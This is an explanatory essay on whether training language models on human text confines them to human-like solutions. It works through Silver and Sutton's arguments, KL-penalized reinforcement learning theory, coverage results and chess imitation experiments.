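# Does training on human solutions confine a model to human-like solutions?

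## The claim, the rival account and the evidence that would separate them

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on text that people wrote. The models learn mathematics from human proofs, programming from human code, and chess from human games and commentary. Developers then train them further, often by rewarding correct answers. Researchers disagree about how much the initial training on human text limits what the later training can achieve.

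One position, which I'll call the strong claim, is that a model trained mainly on human solutions can never find solutions that aren't human-like, whatever training follows. The rival position, the distributional account, is that human data sets how probable each region of solutions is at the start, which makes some regions hard to reach but none impossible. Much of the current argument goes back to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), in which the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton called for AI systems that learn mostly from their own experience. The essay is considerably more careful than the strong claim, although people often take it as support for that claim.

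### Training by imitation, then by reward

Imitation learning trains a model to predict or reproduce recorded human behaviour or text. A language model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token the human author wrote slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the model can produce its own passages by drawing one token after another. This process doesn't check whether a passage is correct.

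Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts by making rewarded attempts more likely. The reward may come from a human judge or from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct or whether a proof checker accepts a formal proof. A reward from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward.

Suppose the training text contains worked solutions to the problem of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Of every 100 solutions, 99 add the numbers one after another and one pairs them from the two ends (1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on), which gives 50 pairs that each add up to 101, or 5,050 in total. A model that imitates this text well will use pairing in about one attempt in a hundred.

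Now a checking program starts to reward the answer 5,050. Suppose long addition gives the right answer 60% of the time, because it has so many steps that can go wrong, and pairing gives it every time. In a simplified version of RL, each round multiplies the probability of each method by its success rate, then rescales the two probabilities to add up to one. The odds of pairing against long addition start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of five thirds every round. After nine rounds they are about even. After twenty, the model uses pairing in more than 99 attempts out of 100, although it has seen no more human text.

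The starting model is the model before the later training. Its prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible solutions before any reward, here 0.99 and 0.01, and its support is the set of outputs to which it gives more than zero probability. This simple scheme only multiplies probabilities, so a method outside the support would stay at zero. Even a method inside the support can take many attempts to find, because a real training program has to estimate success rates by sampling. A method with probability *p* turns up on average once in 1/*p* attempts, which is 100 attempts for pairing and a million for a method with a one-in-a-million chance. The reward cannot reinforce a method until it has turned up.

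### Three ways to resemble human work

The solution space of a problem is the set of all candidate answers, proofs, programs or strategies for it. The term "human-like" is ambiguous, because a solution can resemble human work in its result, in the method used to reach it, or in the internal computation a network uses to carry out that method.

A system's results can be human-like when its methods are not, and the reverse. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the laboratory DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Jeremy Kahn (2026) recalls in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that its 37th move in the second game was so odd that the experts commenting were sure it was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to the win. AlphaGo chose this move, which was foreign to human play, by a method that is familiar in outline. It considered some candidate moves, looked ahead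 and judged the positions that followed. DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics, is closer to the opposite case. It proves theorems that people set in competitions and can also prove themselves, but according to Silver and Sutton it does so quite differently from human mathematicians.

A model's internal computation may also differ from the solution it writes. The model could write out the pairing argument exactly as a schoolbook does, while the network computes the digits 5,050 without using pairs. The written working can't show whether this is happening, so someone has to examine the network's internals.

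Anyone who claims that a model is confined to human-like solutions needs to say in what respect, and evidence about one respect does not automatically apply to another.

### The strong claim as an argument

The strong claim follows from three premises, which it helps to name:

- the copying premise: imitation reproduces human solutions and nothing else;
- the representation premise: imitation installs human representations, that is, human ways of encoding a problem internally;
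- the permanence premise: later training cannot leave what imitation installed.

Copying and permanence together imply that a model's results and methods stay human-like. Representation and permanence together imply the same for its internal computation. Both inferences depend on permanence because the other two premises describe only the starting model, not what happens to it afterwards.

The premise that training teaches a model to copy human text and nothing else is partly right. Training makes the model more likely to produce the token in the human text and less likely to produce the alternatives, even when an alternative is better. If a mathematician wrote a clumsy proof, predicting an elegant one counts as an error. But a model that learned from millions of authors can also combine pieces that no single author combined, and make errors that no author made. Training pulls the model strongly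 towards human work, but how strongly is an empirical question.

Dwarkesh Patel and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the essay, disagreed sharply about the representation premise in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. Patel suggested that a system that can emulate the text of the internet must have built a model of the world. Sutton denied this, saying that such a system mimics people, who do have a model of the world, and that it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

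The answer depends partly on what the training text contains. Much of it records events rather than opinions about them, including tide tables, match results and the output of computer programs. A model that predicts a tide table well is predicting tides, whoever typed the table. The representation premise also has a gap that neither man discussed. Many different computations can produce the same text, so a network that writes like a person may still compute very differently. That premise could therefore be false even if Sutton is right about world models.

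Silver and Sutton themselves give a reason to doubt that the confinement is permanent. A language model can write intermediate results into its own context, the text it reads before producing each token, and then read them back. In principle, this lets it execute arbitrary algorithms. If so, the human origin of its training text doesn't limit which algorithms it could run. But the two accounts differ over which algorithms training would lead it to run.

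### The distributional account and how it could fail

Patel gave a fair statement of the distributional account in a question to Sutton. On this view, imitation gives a model a good prior over reasonable ways to approach a problem, so the model gets some answers right from the start and later training from experience has something to reward. In an essay after the interview, Patel described imitation learning as continuous with RL and complementary to it. Borrowing a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, he likened pretraining data to fossil fuels, which run out but did not put the civilisation that used them on a dead-end track.

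The distributional account has a weakness that its supporters tend to overlook. A language model converts its internal scores into probabilities with a formula that gives every token a probability above zero. Before any sampling settings cut off the rarest tokens, every finite text therefore has some probability under the model, including every correct proof and every unknown winning strategy that somebody could write down. The same is true of a machine that types letters at random. If a model finds an astonishing proof after training by reward, a supporter can reply that the proof was possible all along, and if the model fails, that finding the proof would only have taken more computation. Stated this way, the account is compatible with every outcome and is therefore uninformative.

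To be testable, the account must predict that solutions with lower starting probabilities take more attempts, or more computation, to find under a stated reward and a stated way of generating attempts. An experimenter can then estimate the starting probabilities of several solutions, train the model, and check whether the rarer ones took longer to find. If they did not, the result counts against the account.

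Even this leaves room for cheating, mostly unintended. The exact wording of any solution, even an ordinary one, is extremely improbable, so the relevant quantity is the total probability of all texts that use a given method. The experimenter has to decide which texts belong together before seeing which solution won. Otherwise, they can group the texts so that the winning method's starting probability comes out at almost any value.

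Rewards for intermediate steps pose a harder problem, because the fault lies in the simple form of the account rather than in anybody's procedure. Suppose a solution needs six unusual steps in a row, each with a probability of one in a hundred, so that the whole solution has a probability of one in a trillion. If only the finished solution earns a reward, the expected wait is a trillion attempts. If each step earns its own reward, and the model learns each before it tries the next, the expected wait is about 100 attempts per step, or 600 in total. The starting probability of the whole solution therefore does not determine the wait on its own. A careful version of the account has to use the probability of the next rewarded step, given what the model has already learned, and specify in advance which steps earn a reward.

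The arithmetic also shows why the two accounts are sometimes hard to tell apart in practice. If a solution departs from human habit at thirty points, with a one-in-ten chance at each and no reward until the end, the expected wait is 10³⁰ attempts, more than anyone will ever make. Although the strong claim is then false in principle, it is effectively true for that solution and that training method. This seems to be the strongest argument for the claim, and it has some force.

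The strong claim also becomes impossible to refute if its defender calls every surprising solution a recombination of human ideas, since any proof uses some known lemma and any Go move belongs to a game that people invented. The remedy is again to decide beforehand what would count as going beyond human work, such as a move to which strong players give almost no chance, or a method that is absent from a corpus whose contents are known.

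Sutton complained to Patel that people have fed language models so much that nobody really knows what information they started with, and he called this one reason they make for poor science. He is right at least about the present question, because when a large commercial model solves a hard problem, outsiders usually cannot tell how probable the solution was beforehand or whether something like it was in the training text. A small model whose training history is fully known can provide better evidence, even if it achieves much less.

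### What Silver, Sutton and others have said

One would look first to Richard Sutton and David Silver for a defense of the strong claim. Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning. Silver, his former student, worked on AlphaGo and its successors and until recently led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind.

Silver and Sutton's essay makes two claims about limits. The first is that imitating humans "in isolation" has not achieved, and likely cannot achieve, superhuman intelligence across many important topics and tasks. "In isolation" restricts this claim to models that receive no other training, and "likely" makes it a forecast. The second, stronger claim concerns models that do receive other training, and it allows no exceptions.

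The other limit comes from the reward. When a human expert judges a model's output before anyone has seen what it leads to, the model cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton write that this usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling. Suppose human raters had scored AlphaGo's moves one at a time and taken its 37th move for a blunder. The next update would have made that move less probable. If the reward had instead been the result of the game, the same starting model would have gained from the move. Silver and Sutton call such rewards grounded, because they come from the consequences of an action in its environment.

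The essay's statement that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" is about human-centric RL, its term for training in which people's judgements supply the reward. The statement therefore restates the point about the judge, although it reads like the strong claim when it stands alone.

Other passages count directly against the idea that the confinement is permanent. Silver and Sutton observe that an agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about physics in terms of spirits, and one trained 1,000 years ago in terms of God. Their remedy for such inherited errors is to let the agent test its assumptions against the world, which makes sense only if an agent can shed what it inherited. Their main example of progress, AlphaProof, also started from human work. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred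 million more through RL with a proof checker. They write that this let it explore possibilities beyond the existing proofs. This evidence is only suggestive, because the essay doesn't measure how improbable the new proofs were for the starting model. Without that measurement, we can't tell how much starting from human proofs helped or hindered AlphaProof.

Retellings of the essay have been less careful. The Decoder's news summary, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, says that AI which learns by imitation "won't be truly creative", dropping the essay's qualifiers "likely" and "in isolation". Kahn's report on Silver's departure from DeepMind goes further, saying that purists such as Silver think AI must discard human knowledge and learn from scratch on the way to superintelligence. This is closer to the strong claim than anything in the essay, but it is a reporter's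 paraphrase. Kahn also quotes Silver from an April 2025 podcast, where he says that going beyond what humans know will need a different type of method, in which AIs figure things out for themselves. A model that began with human text could in principle use such a method. The argument Kahn attaches to his paraphrase is again that human raters would mark down a move like AlphaGo's 37th, but AlphaGo itself started by learning from human games.

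Sutton's emphasis, or perhaps only his tone, has shifted over the past year. In the interview with Patel, he rejected the idea that imitation supplies a good prior. He argued that a prior is an initial belief about some truth, and that predicting human text involves no goal, so there is no right thing to say and nothing for the belief to be about. This is an objection to the word "prior". In the distributional account, a prior is the set of probabilities from which later training starts, and those exist whether or not they express a belief about anything. Once training includes a reward, there is also a right thing to do. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where he agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof.

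When pressed on why one could not begin with a language model and continue from experience, Richard Sutton said that in principle one always could: "There's never any reason why that has to be bad." But he said that in practice it had always turned out badly. This is the lesson of his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which holds that methods that scale with computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He speculated that this happens because people, rather than the networks, get locked into the human-knowledge approach. Later in the conversation he described the bitter lesson as an observation about seventy years of history that need not hold for the next seventy.

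By 2026 Sutton sounded more conciliatory. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia, he said that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that prior knowledge and learning ought to be friends. He called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they allowed an enormous growth in computation but were then held back by the finite stock of human text. Javed, a former student with whom he founded the company Oak Lab, did not object to any amount of pretraining, the first long stage of imitation, but complained that models stop learning once people start to use them. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and has since left to found Core Automation, also sees continuous learning as a missing piece.

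Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's weights, starts from random weights. In the same podcast, Sutton explained that training gradually uses up the variety this randomness supplies. His group's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding new units with random weights. Javed said that he would train a new model from scratch rather than apply their new algorithms to an existing one. At first, this might seem to mean that a network which has learned from people is permanently unfit for anything else.

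That reading is wrong. Long training itself causes the loss of variety, and would do so even in a network trained entirely on games against itself. Javed wants a fresh start because the new algorithms learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, for instance by finding a separate rate of change for every weight, so they have to be present from the beginning. He proposes training a new foundation model from scratch, the same kind of broadly trained network as before, and is not trying to get rid of human text.

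Silver now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that is the plainest bet against starting from human data. Its backer Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, says the company builds systems that learn beyond the limits of human-generated data. Another backer summarises the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." (Huang and Lin, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that it has since hired several DeepMind veterans and remains committed to RL, but he gives no experimental results.

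Starting without human data would be reasonable whether human habits are permanent or only hard to unlearn. Neither Silver nor Sutton argues in these statements that a model that began with human data can never move away from it. That stronger claim is still worth testing because many people draw that simple conclusion from the statements, and because disproving it would leave open how hard the habits are to unlearn.

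### What each account predicts

Human-like solutions are weak evidence of confinement when a problem has only one good solution, because any learner would end up with it. Comparisons with learners that never saw human data, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, therefore matter as much as tests on models that did. Sutton made a related remark to Patel, that a system finding the only way to solve a problem reveals little about how well it generalises.

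| Observation | Strong claim | Distributional account |
|---|---|---|
| A solution absent from human work, and rare in the starting model, becomes common after further training | Rules it out | Expects it if the reward favours the solution, and expects it later the rarer the solution was |
| Runs from a human start and from a random start converge on a solution outside human work | Rules it out for the human start | Expects it, given enough varied attempts; either start may get there first |
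| The two runs stay apart however long training lasts | Expects it wherever the best solution lies outside human work | Allows it while the better solution is too improbable to turn up; counts as a failure if the solution turns up, earns more reward and still does not spread |
| A learner without human data arrives at human-like solutions | Allows it, but resemblance to human work is then poor evidence that human data caused it | Expects it where the problem has few good solutions |
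| Rare solutions cost no more to find than common ones, under the same reward | Makes no prediction | Rules it out |

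## What theory says about leaving the starting distribution

If imitation gave some solutions a probability of exactly zero, later training could not reach them, because reweighting cannot raise a zero. The first question is therefore whether a language model ever assigns a probability of zero.

### Zero probability and very small probability

The formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities is called the softmax. It takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

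probability of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

This fraction is always above zero because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. The probability of a whole text is a product of such fractions. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Invisible Leash* that an ordinary softmax gives some probability to every finite text that the generation rules permit. The probabilities can be tiny. A token that scores 30 points below the top token has less than one chance in ten trillion.

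Wu and colleagues therefore separate exact support from practical access. They count a question as accessible if the model's chance of answering it correctly in one attempt is above some small threshold. Training can raise that chance above the threshold without changing the exact support, which already contained every possible answer.

Truncated sampling does reduce some probabilities to exactly zero. Many systems sample tokens with a temperature and a top-p cut-off. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less so. The cut-off keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p* and drops the rest. Suppose a model gives a habitual step 90% and an unusual one 10%. A temperature of 0.6 raises both probabilities to the power 1/0.6 and rescales them, which leaves the unusual step with 2.5%. The habitual step now has 97.5%, so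 a cut-off of 0.95 removes the unusual one. Wu and colleagues used these same two settings in some of their measurements.

The cut-off makes any solution that needs this step impossible to sample, even though the softmax gave the step a one-in-ten chance. If a training program generates its attempts this way, the reward cannot directly reinforce such a solution. The step can become available again if an operator removes the cut-off or if updates from other attempts raise the step's probability above it.

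Even if a token has a positive probability, training may not be able to make it likely. In many models, the last layer scores a token by multiplying the network's internal state by a vector that belongs to that token. If that vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, the token's score is the same weighted average of their scores and can never exceed the highest of them. *Stolen Probability* (2020) describes this effect and reports that it is relatively common in smaller language models. More generally, *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains that such a layer can express only a subset of all possible distributions over the vocabulary. These limits come from the shape of the output layer and would also affect a network trained on random text, so they are not specific to solutions that differ from human work.

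### The optimum under a KL penalty

If reward is the only goal, the best a model can do is to produce nothing but the top-scoring text, or several texts if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. To prevent it, developers often add a KL penalty, a term that charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the starting model. They then maximise

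average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀(x) is the starting model's probability for a text x, and π(x) is the trained model's. KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over texts drawn from the trained model. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

The best possible π has a simple form, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Define a new distribution

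π₁(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward for x, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π₁(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes the terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β × KL(π, π₁)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π₁, so the objective is highest there. At this optimum, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

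Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the weight of the evidence and rescales the result. Here π₀ is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and π₁ is the posterior. If a text with a prior above zero earns more reward than every other text, a small enough β brings its posterior probability arbitrarily close to one.

The Bayesian reading also separates choosing a target from reaching it. The target, π₁, may lie outside the distributions that a given network can express. Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary and note that it does not yet explain why, as other researchers had observed, the average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

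### The formula with numbers

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and β is 0.05. The optimum then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/0.05) = e²⁰, or about 485 million. If a correct answer starts with a probability of one in a million, its probability rises to 99.8% (odds of about 485 to 1), while a starting probability of one in a trillion rises to only about 0.05%.

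The outcomes differ so much because the penalty for moving all the probability onto the solution is smaller than the reward in one case and larger in the other. For a solution that starts at probability *p*, this penalty is β × log(1/*p*). That is 0.69 for the one-in-a-million solution and 1.38 for the one-in-a-trillion solution, while the reward is 1 in both cases.

| Starting probability | Probability at the optimum, β = 0.05 | β at which the optimum gives it one half | Average draws to meet it once |
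|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 99.8% | 0.072 | a million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 33% | 0.048 | a billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.05% | 0.036 | a trillion |
| 10⁻²⁰ | about 5 in a trillion | 0.022 | 10²⁰ |

Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.036 raises the probability of the one-in-a-trillion solution from 0.05% to one half. Developers set β, so they can remove the barrier in the formula with a modest change. Several recent training recipes omit the penalty. But no setting of β reduces the number of draws needed to find such a solution, which grows in direct proportion to the solution's rarity.

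Wu and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 1 and 0, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If a familiar proof starts out 10,000 times as probable as an unfamiliar one and the checker accepts both, the familiar proof is still 10,000 times as probable at the optimum. Such a reward therefore does not favor unfamiliar methods over human methods that already work.

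This changes the earlier example of adding the numbers from 1 to 100. Pairing overtook long addition in that example because the simplified scheme fixed long addition's success rate at 60%. If the model can learn to separate its correct long additions from its faulty ones, the optimum keeps the correct ones, and pairing rises to only about 1.7% of attempts, even as β approaches zero. Pairing can take over only if long addition keeps failing or the reward also counts something else, such as brevity. A trained model may therefore still solve problems in a human way simply because that way received full reward.

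### Finding an answer before rewarding it

The formula uses the reward r(x) of every text, including texts no one has generated, but a training program has only the rewards of the answers it has sampled. If correct answers get a reward of 1, incorrect ones get 0, and there is no penalty, the basic algorithm's estimated update is zero for any batch without a correct answer.

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If a solution has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt, a million attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once, and three million have a 95% chance. If the chance per attempt is one in a trillion, a million attempts have only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing it.

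The same expression limits what anyone can infer from failure. Wu and colleagues calculate that if 8,192 attempts all fail, the chance of success per attempt is below 0.037%, or about one in 2,700, with 95% confidence. The true chance could be one in 3,000 or one in a trillion. Repeated failure is therefore very weak evidence that a solution is permanently beyond a model's reach.

Wu and colleagues also prove that if training reached the exact optimum for each question, the expected chance of solving that question within any fixed number of attempts could not fall. Trained models sometimes fail on problems that the starting model could solve, as a later section describes. These failures must come from something the proof leaves out, such as finite samples, imperfect optimisation or weights shared between questions.

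In the earlier example of six unusual steps, the timing of the reward made a large difference, and that difference grows with the number of steps. With twenty such steps, each with a probability of 0.1 given the steps before it, and a reward only at the end, one attempt in 10²⁰ succeeds. A machine making ten billion attempts a second would need about 300 years on average. If a checker confirms each step as the model takes it, the model needs about 200 draws on average.

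The second search depends on a checker that recognises the right unusual step when it appears. A proof checker can confirm that a line follows from the lines above it, but not that it leads towards the theorem. A human judge may have a view about where the line leads, but could also reject the step for being unusual, as Silver and Sutton warned. The reduction from 10²⁰ to 200 comes from information about intermediate steps, which somebody has to supply.

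### Coverage and running time

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove theorems about these sampling requirements. They separately count reward queries, which are the answers someone has to check, and the number of times the learner has to sample from the model, which stands in for running time.

In general, coverage describes how readily a model produces an optimal solution when sampled. The coefficient that Foster and colleagues use compares the starting model with the optimum under the KL penalty. It is the largest ratio, across all prompts and responses, of a response's probability at the optimum to its probability under the starting model. A larger number means worse coverage. With β at 0.05 and a reward of 1, the coefficient is about 998,000 for the one-in-a-million solution. For the one-in-a-trillion solution,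 it is about 485 million rather than a trillion, because that solution's probability is only 0.05% at the optimum. The coefficient can never exceed exp(R/β), where R is the largest possible reward.

A model can learn from few checked answers even without good coverage. Foster and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm, XPO, that seeks out informative responses. The number of rewards it needs depends on the desired accuracy and the number of features that describe a response, but not on coverage. But nobody knows how to carry out XPO's updates in a reasonable amount of time.

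Their lower bound explains part of the difficulty. It applies to learners that can obtain responses only by sampling, either from the starting model or from reweighted versions of it. With a largest reward of 1, a learner that works across the whole class of problems has to do one of two things. It must check at least an eighth of all possible responses, or it must draw a number of samples at least of the order of the smallest of three quantities:

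- the coverage coefficient;
- exp(1/(2β));
- exp(β²d/2), where *d* is the number of features.

The proof uses a problem in which only one of many responses is good, and the learner has to find it. The learner can try different settings of the weights until one points almost exactly at that response, which takes a number of attempts exponential in *d*. It can also sample from the starting model until the response appears, which takes about as many samples as the coverage coefficient.

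At a β of 0.05, exp(1/(2β)) is only about 22,000, so the theorem doesn't establish that a learner needs a million draws at that penalty, let alone a trillion. The bound is also a worst-case result. Some problems require the number of draws it gives, but others may have structure that a learner can exploit. The theorem doesn't cover a learner that receives a candidate solution from a person or a separate search program.

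The same researchers designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that learns from few rewards. It draws many responses from the starting model but requests rewards only when a pair of responses differs in a direction it has not yet explored. It uses those rewards to estimate the reward function, then uses the estimate to filter further draws from the starting model, accepting promising responses more often. Poor coverage increases the number of draws, and therefore the running time, but barely changes the number of rewards needed.

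This usefully refines the distributional account. The starting probabilities determine how much computation a learner needs, but a well-designed learner need not require a correspondingly large amount of feedback. The difference matters most where checking is slow, for instance when every check is a laboratory experiment.

Foster and colleagues also prove a result about long responses that resembles the twenty-step example. They define a second coefficient as the largest ratio for a single step, given the steps before it, where a step can be a token or something longer, such as a lemma. This coefficient can be at most 2 while the coefficient for whole responses is at least 2 to the power of the number of steps, which is more than a million for twenty steps. They give an algorithm whose running time depends on the single-step coefficient, even though the reward arrives only for complete responses.

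The saving depends on strong assumptions. The algorithm must be able to return to any earlier point in a response and continue from there. At every step, the optimal model must also be a simple function of features known in advance, and those features must supply the guidance that the step-by-step checker gave in the example.

### How training can lose good coverage

The difficulty so far has been that the starting model rarely finds the answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can also go wrong when the starting model is good.

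They instead measure coverage by the average number of draws needed to get an optimal response. For each prompt, this is one divided by the probability that the model gives such a response. They then average this number over prompts, and smaller is again better. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the model's chance of an optimal response is one half on one and one in a million on the other. Coverage is then about 500,000 by this measure. Foster and colleagues' measure, which uses only the worst case and depends on β, gives about 998,000 when β is 0.05.

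REINFORCE is the algorithm that fails. PPO and GRPO, which developers widely use to train language models by reward, are based on it. Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt, on which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Drawing 26 responses from that model and keeping the best would therefore succeed more than 99% of the time. Under REINFORCE, however, the probability of the best response falls almost to zero before recovering, even as the average reward keeps rising. Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse.

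Average reward can rise while the best response becomes rarer, as in this small example of my own. The best response earns 1 and has a probability of 17%. A runner-up earns 0.9 and has a probability of 50%. Hundreds of responses that earn 0 share the remaining 33%. The average reward is therefore 0.62. REINFORCE changes each response's score by an amount proportional to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This product is 0.17 × 0.38, or about 0.065, for the best response and 0.50 × 0.28, or 0.14, for the runner-up. The runner-up's score rises more than twice as fast because the runner-up is more common. After one update with a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward has risen from 0.620 to 0.625, while the probability of the best response has fallen from 17.00% to 16.94%.

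The decline in this example is slight, but in the problem that Huang and colleagues construct, it is exponential. If ε is the remaining gap between the model's average reward and the maximum, the number of draws needed to find the best response at some point reaches roughly exp(1/√ε), ignoring constants. That is about 22,000 draws for a gap of 0.01 and 485 million for a gap of 0.0025. The number of update steps grows at least as fast, because the updates shrink along with the probability of the best response.

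The collapse doesn't depend on sampling luck, because Huang and colleagues assume that the algorithm knows the exact direction of improvement at every step. They also give each response its own score, so that changes to one can't interfere with another. The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse. It has to be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty begins to pull the model back only after most of the coverage has gone.

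*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) describes a related effect at the level of single tokens, in which training with verifiable rewards pushes probability towards whichever next token already ranks first. Rewarding a successful attempt widens the top token's lead. Penalising a failed attempt frees some probability, which goes disproportionately to tokens that were already likely.

Huang and colleagues analyse a remedy that resets the reference model. At the start of each training round, the program makes the current model the new reference. It then applies a strong penalty for moving away from that reference, so the model changes only a little in each round. If the program solved each round exactly, every round would multiply the probabilities by another factor of exp(reward/β).

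With a β of 0.5, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4. Ten rounds have the same effect as a single optimisation at a β of 0.05, and raise the probability of the one-in-a-million solution to 99.8%. Fourteen rounds raise the probability of the one-in-a-trillion solution to 59%. Resets thus remove the tie to the starting model that a fixed penalty imposes, while keeping each round small enough to manage.

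Huang and colleagues prove that the method also works when the program solves each round only approximately, provided that the errors are small enough. On most prompts (at least 79% of them for 100 rounds), the model still gives optimal responses at least half as often as the starting model did. The permitted error is very small. With 100 rounds and a starting coverage of 6, each round has to come within a KL divergence of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of its target. They say common practice is to take one to four update steps per round, so the theorem supports the idea of resetting more than it guarantees the result of any particular training run.

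Resets preserve the coverage a model already has but don't add to it. For a version of PPO with resets, the guaranteed bound on update steps and samples grows in inverse proportion to the probability the starting model gives a solution, so a solution with a probability of one in a trillion still contributes a factor of a trillion to the bound.

### What the theorems assume about representations

These results count against the permanence premise as a claim about outputs. In theory, a model need not stay near its starting distribution forever, but some combinations of problem, algorithm and starting probabilities can keep it there for an impractically long time.

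These results are much less informative about internal computation. The collapse theorem uses a tabular model, which has a separate adjustable number for every response and no internal representation. The guarantee for PPO with resets assumes frozen features, meaning that a fixed function describes each response by a list of numbers and training changes only the weights on those numbers. The lower bound and the algorithms of Foster and colleagues use the same kind of model, which the researchers compare to a language model in which training adjusts only the last layer.

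Frozen features allow some transfer between problems, but only through what the features already encode. Real training usually changes many layers, which can raise or lower the number of draws needed to find a rare solution. Practice on easier problems might teach a network something that makes a solution to a harder problem more likely before anyone has sampled that solution. *p* would then rise during training, and an estimate of 1/*p* draws based on its starting value would be too high. Training could also damage features that a rare solution needs.

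More importantly, a theorem that assumes fixed features can't show whether training by reward would replace them. If pretraining gave a network human ways of encoding a problem, the proof assumes those encodings don't change. Foster and colleagues cite some evidence that the later training of large models behaves approximately as if the features were frozen. If that were true in general, a model could reach results and methods far from human work while still building them out of features learned from human text.

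## Models trained only to imitate people

Researchers can test the premise that imitation reproduces only human solutions. They train a model, without any reward, on the work of people whose skill they know, then check whether the model does better than any of them.

### Learning chess from weak players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, ran this test with chess. They took about a billion human games from the website Lichess and kept only those whose players were rated below a cap. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the text of these games one character at a time. The text contained each game's moves and result, but not the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. Three of the models had caps of 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each played 300 games against weakened settings of Stockfish, a strong chess program,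 and lost any game in which it failed to write a legal move in five tries.

The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both surpassed the players they had learned from. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks the most likely character, Zhang and colleagues put both at around 1500, although elsewhere in the paper they give about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. A player rated 1450 should score about 93% of the points against one rated 1000. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap. At a temperature of 1, where a model samples from the probabilities it has learned, none of the three models surpassed its cap.

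These ratings come from games against Stockfish, whose own rating came from games against programs that copy human players of known strength. An error of 100 points in these comparisons would still leave the first model far above its sources, but the second model's lead of about 200 points is less certain. Both models were modest players. By Stockfish's estimate, the first would lose more games than it won against Stockfish's lowest level, which is rated about 1550.

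### How a vote removes mistakes

The failure at a temperature of 1 follows from averaging. Suppose every player is equally likely to have made the move in any given position. A model that fits the games perfectly then gives each move the average of the players' probabilities, so its average result is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best player's. If three players find the best move 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the model finds it 60% of the time.

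A lower temperature changes this. Suppose players find the best move 60% of the time and split their errors evenly among four other moves, at 10% each. A temperature of 0.5 raises the model's chance of playing the best move to 90%, and a temperature of 0.25 raises it to 99.7%. A model that always chooses the most common move is always right. This holds even if the players are usually wrong. If they find the best move 30% of the time and play seven others 10% of the time each, the best move is still the most common one.

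This amounts to a vote among the players, and it fails when most of them make the same mistake. Suppose 60% make the same capture and 40% see that it loses a piece and play a better move. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the better move 40% of the time. At 0.5, this falls to 31%, and a model that always chooses the most common move never plays it. A low temperature therefore removes blunders, but it also removes good moves that few people would consider, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

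The chess models also choose the most likely character at each step, rather than the most likely whole move. If 40% of players move the queen to one particular square and 60% move a knight to one of three squares, 20% each, the most likely first character is the N for knight. The model then plays a knight move, even though the queen move was the most common single move.

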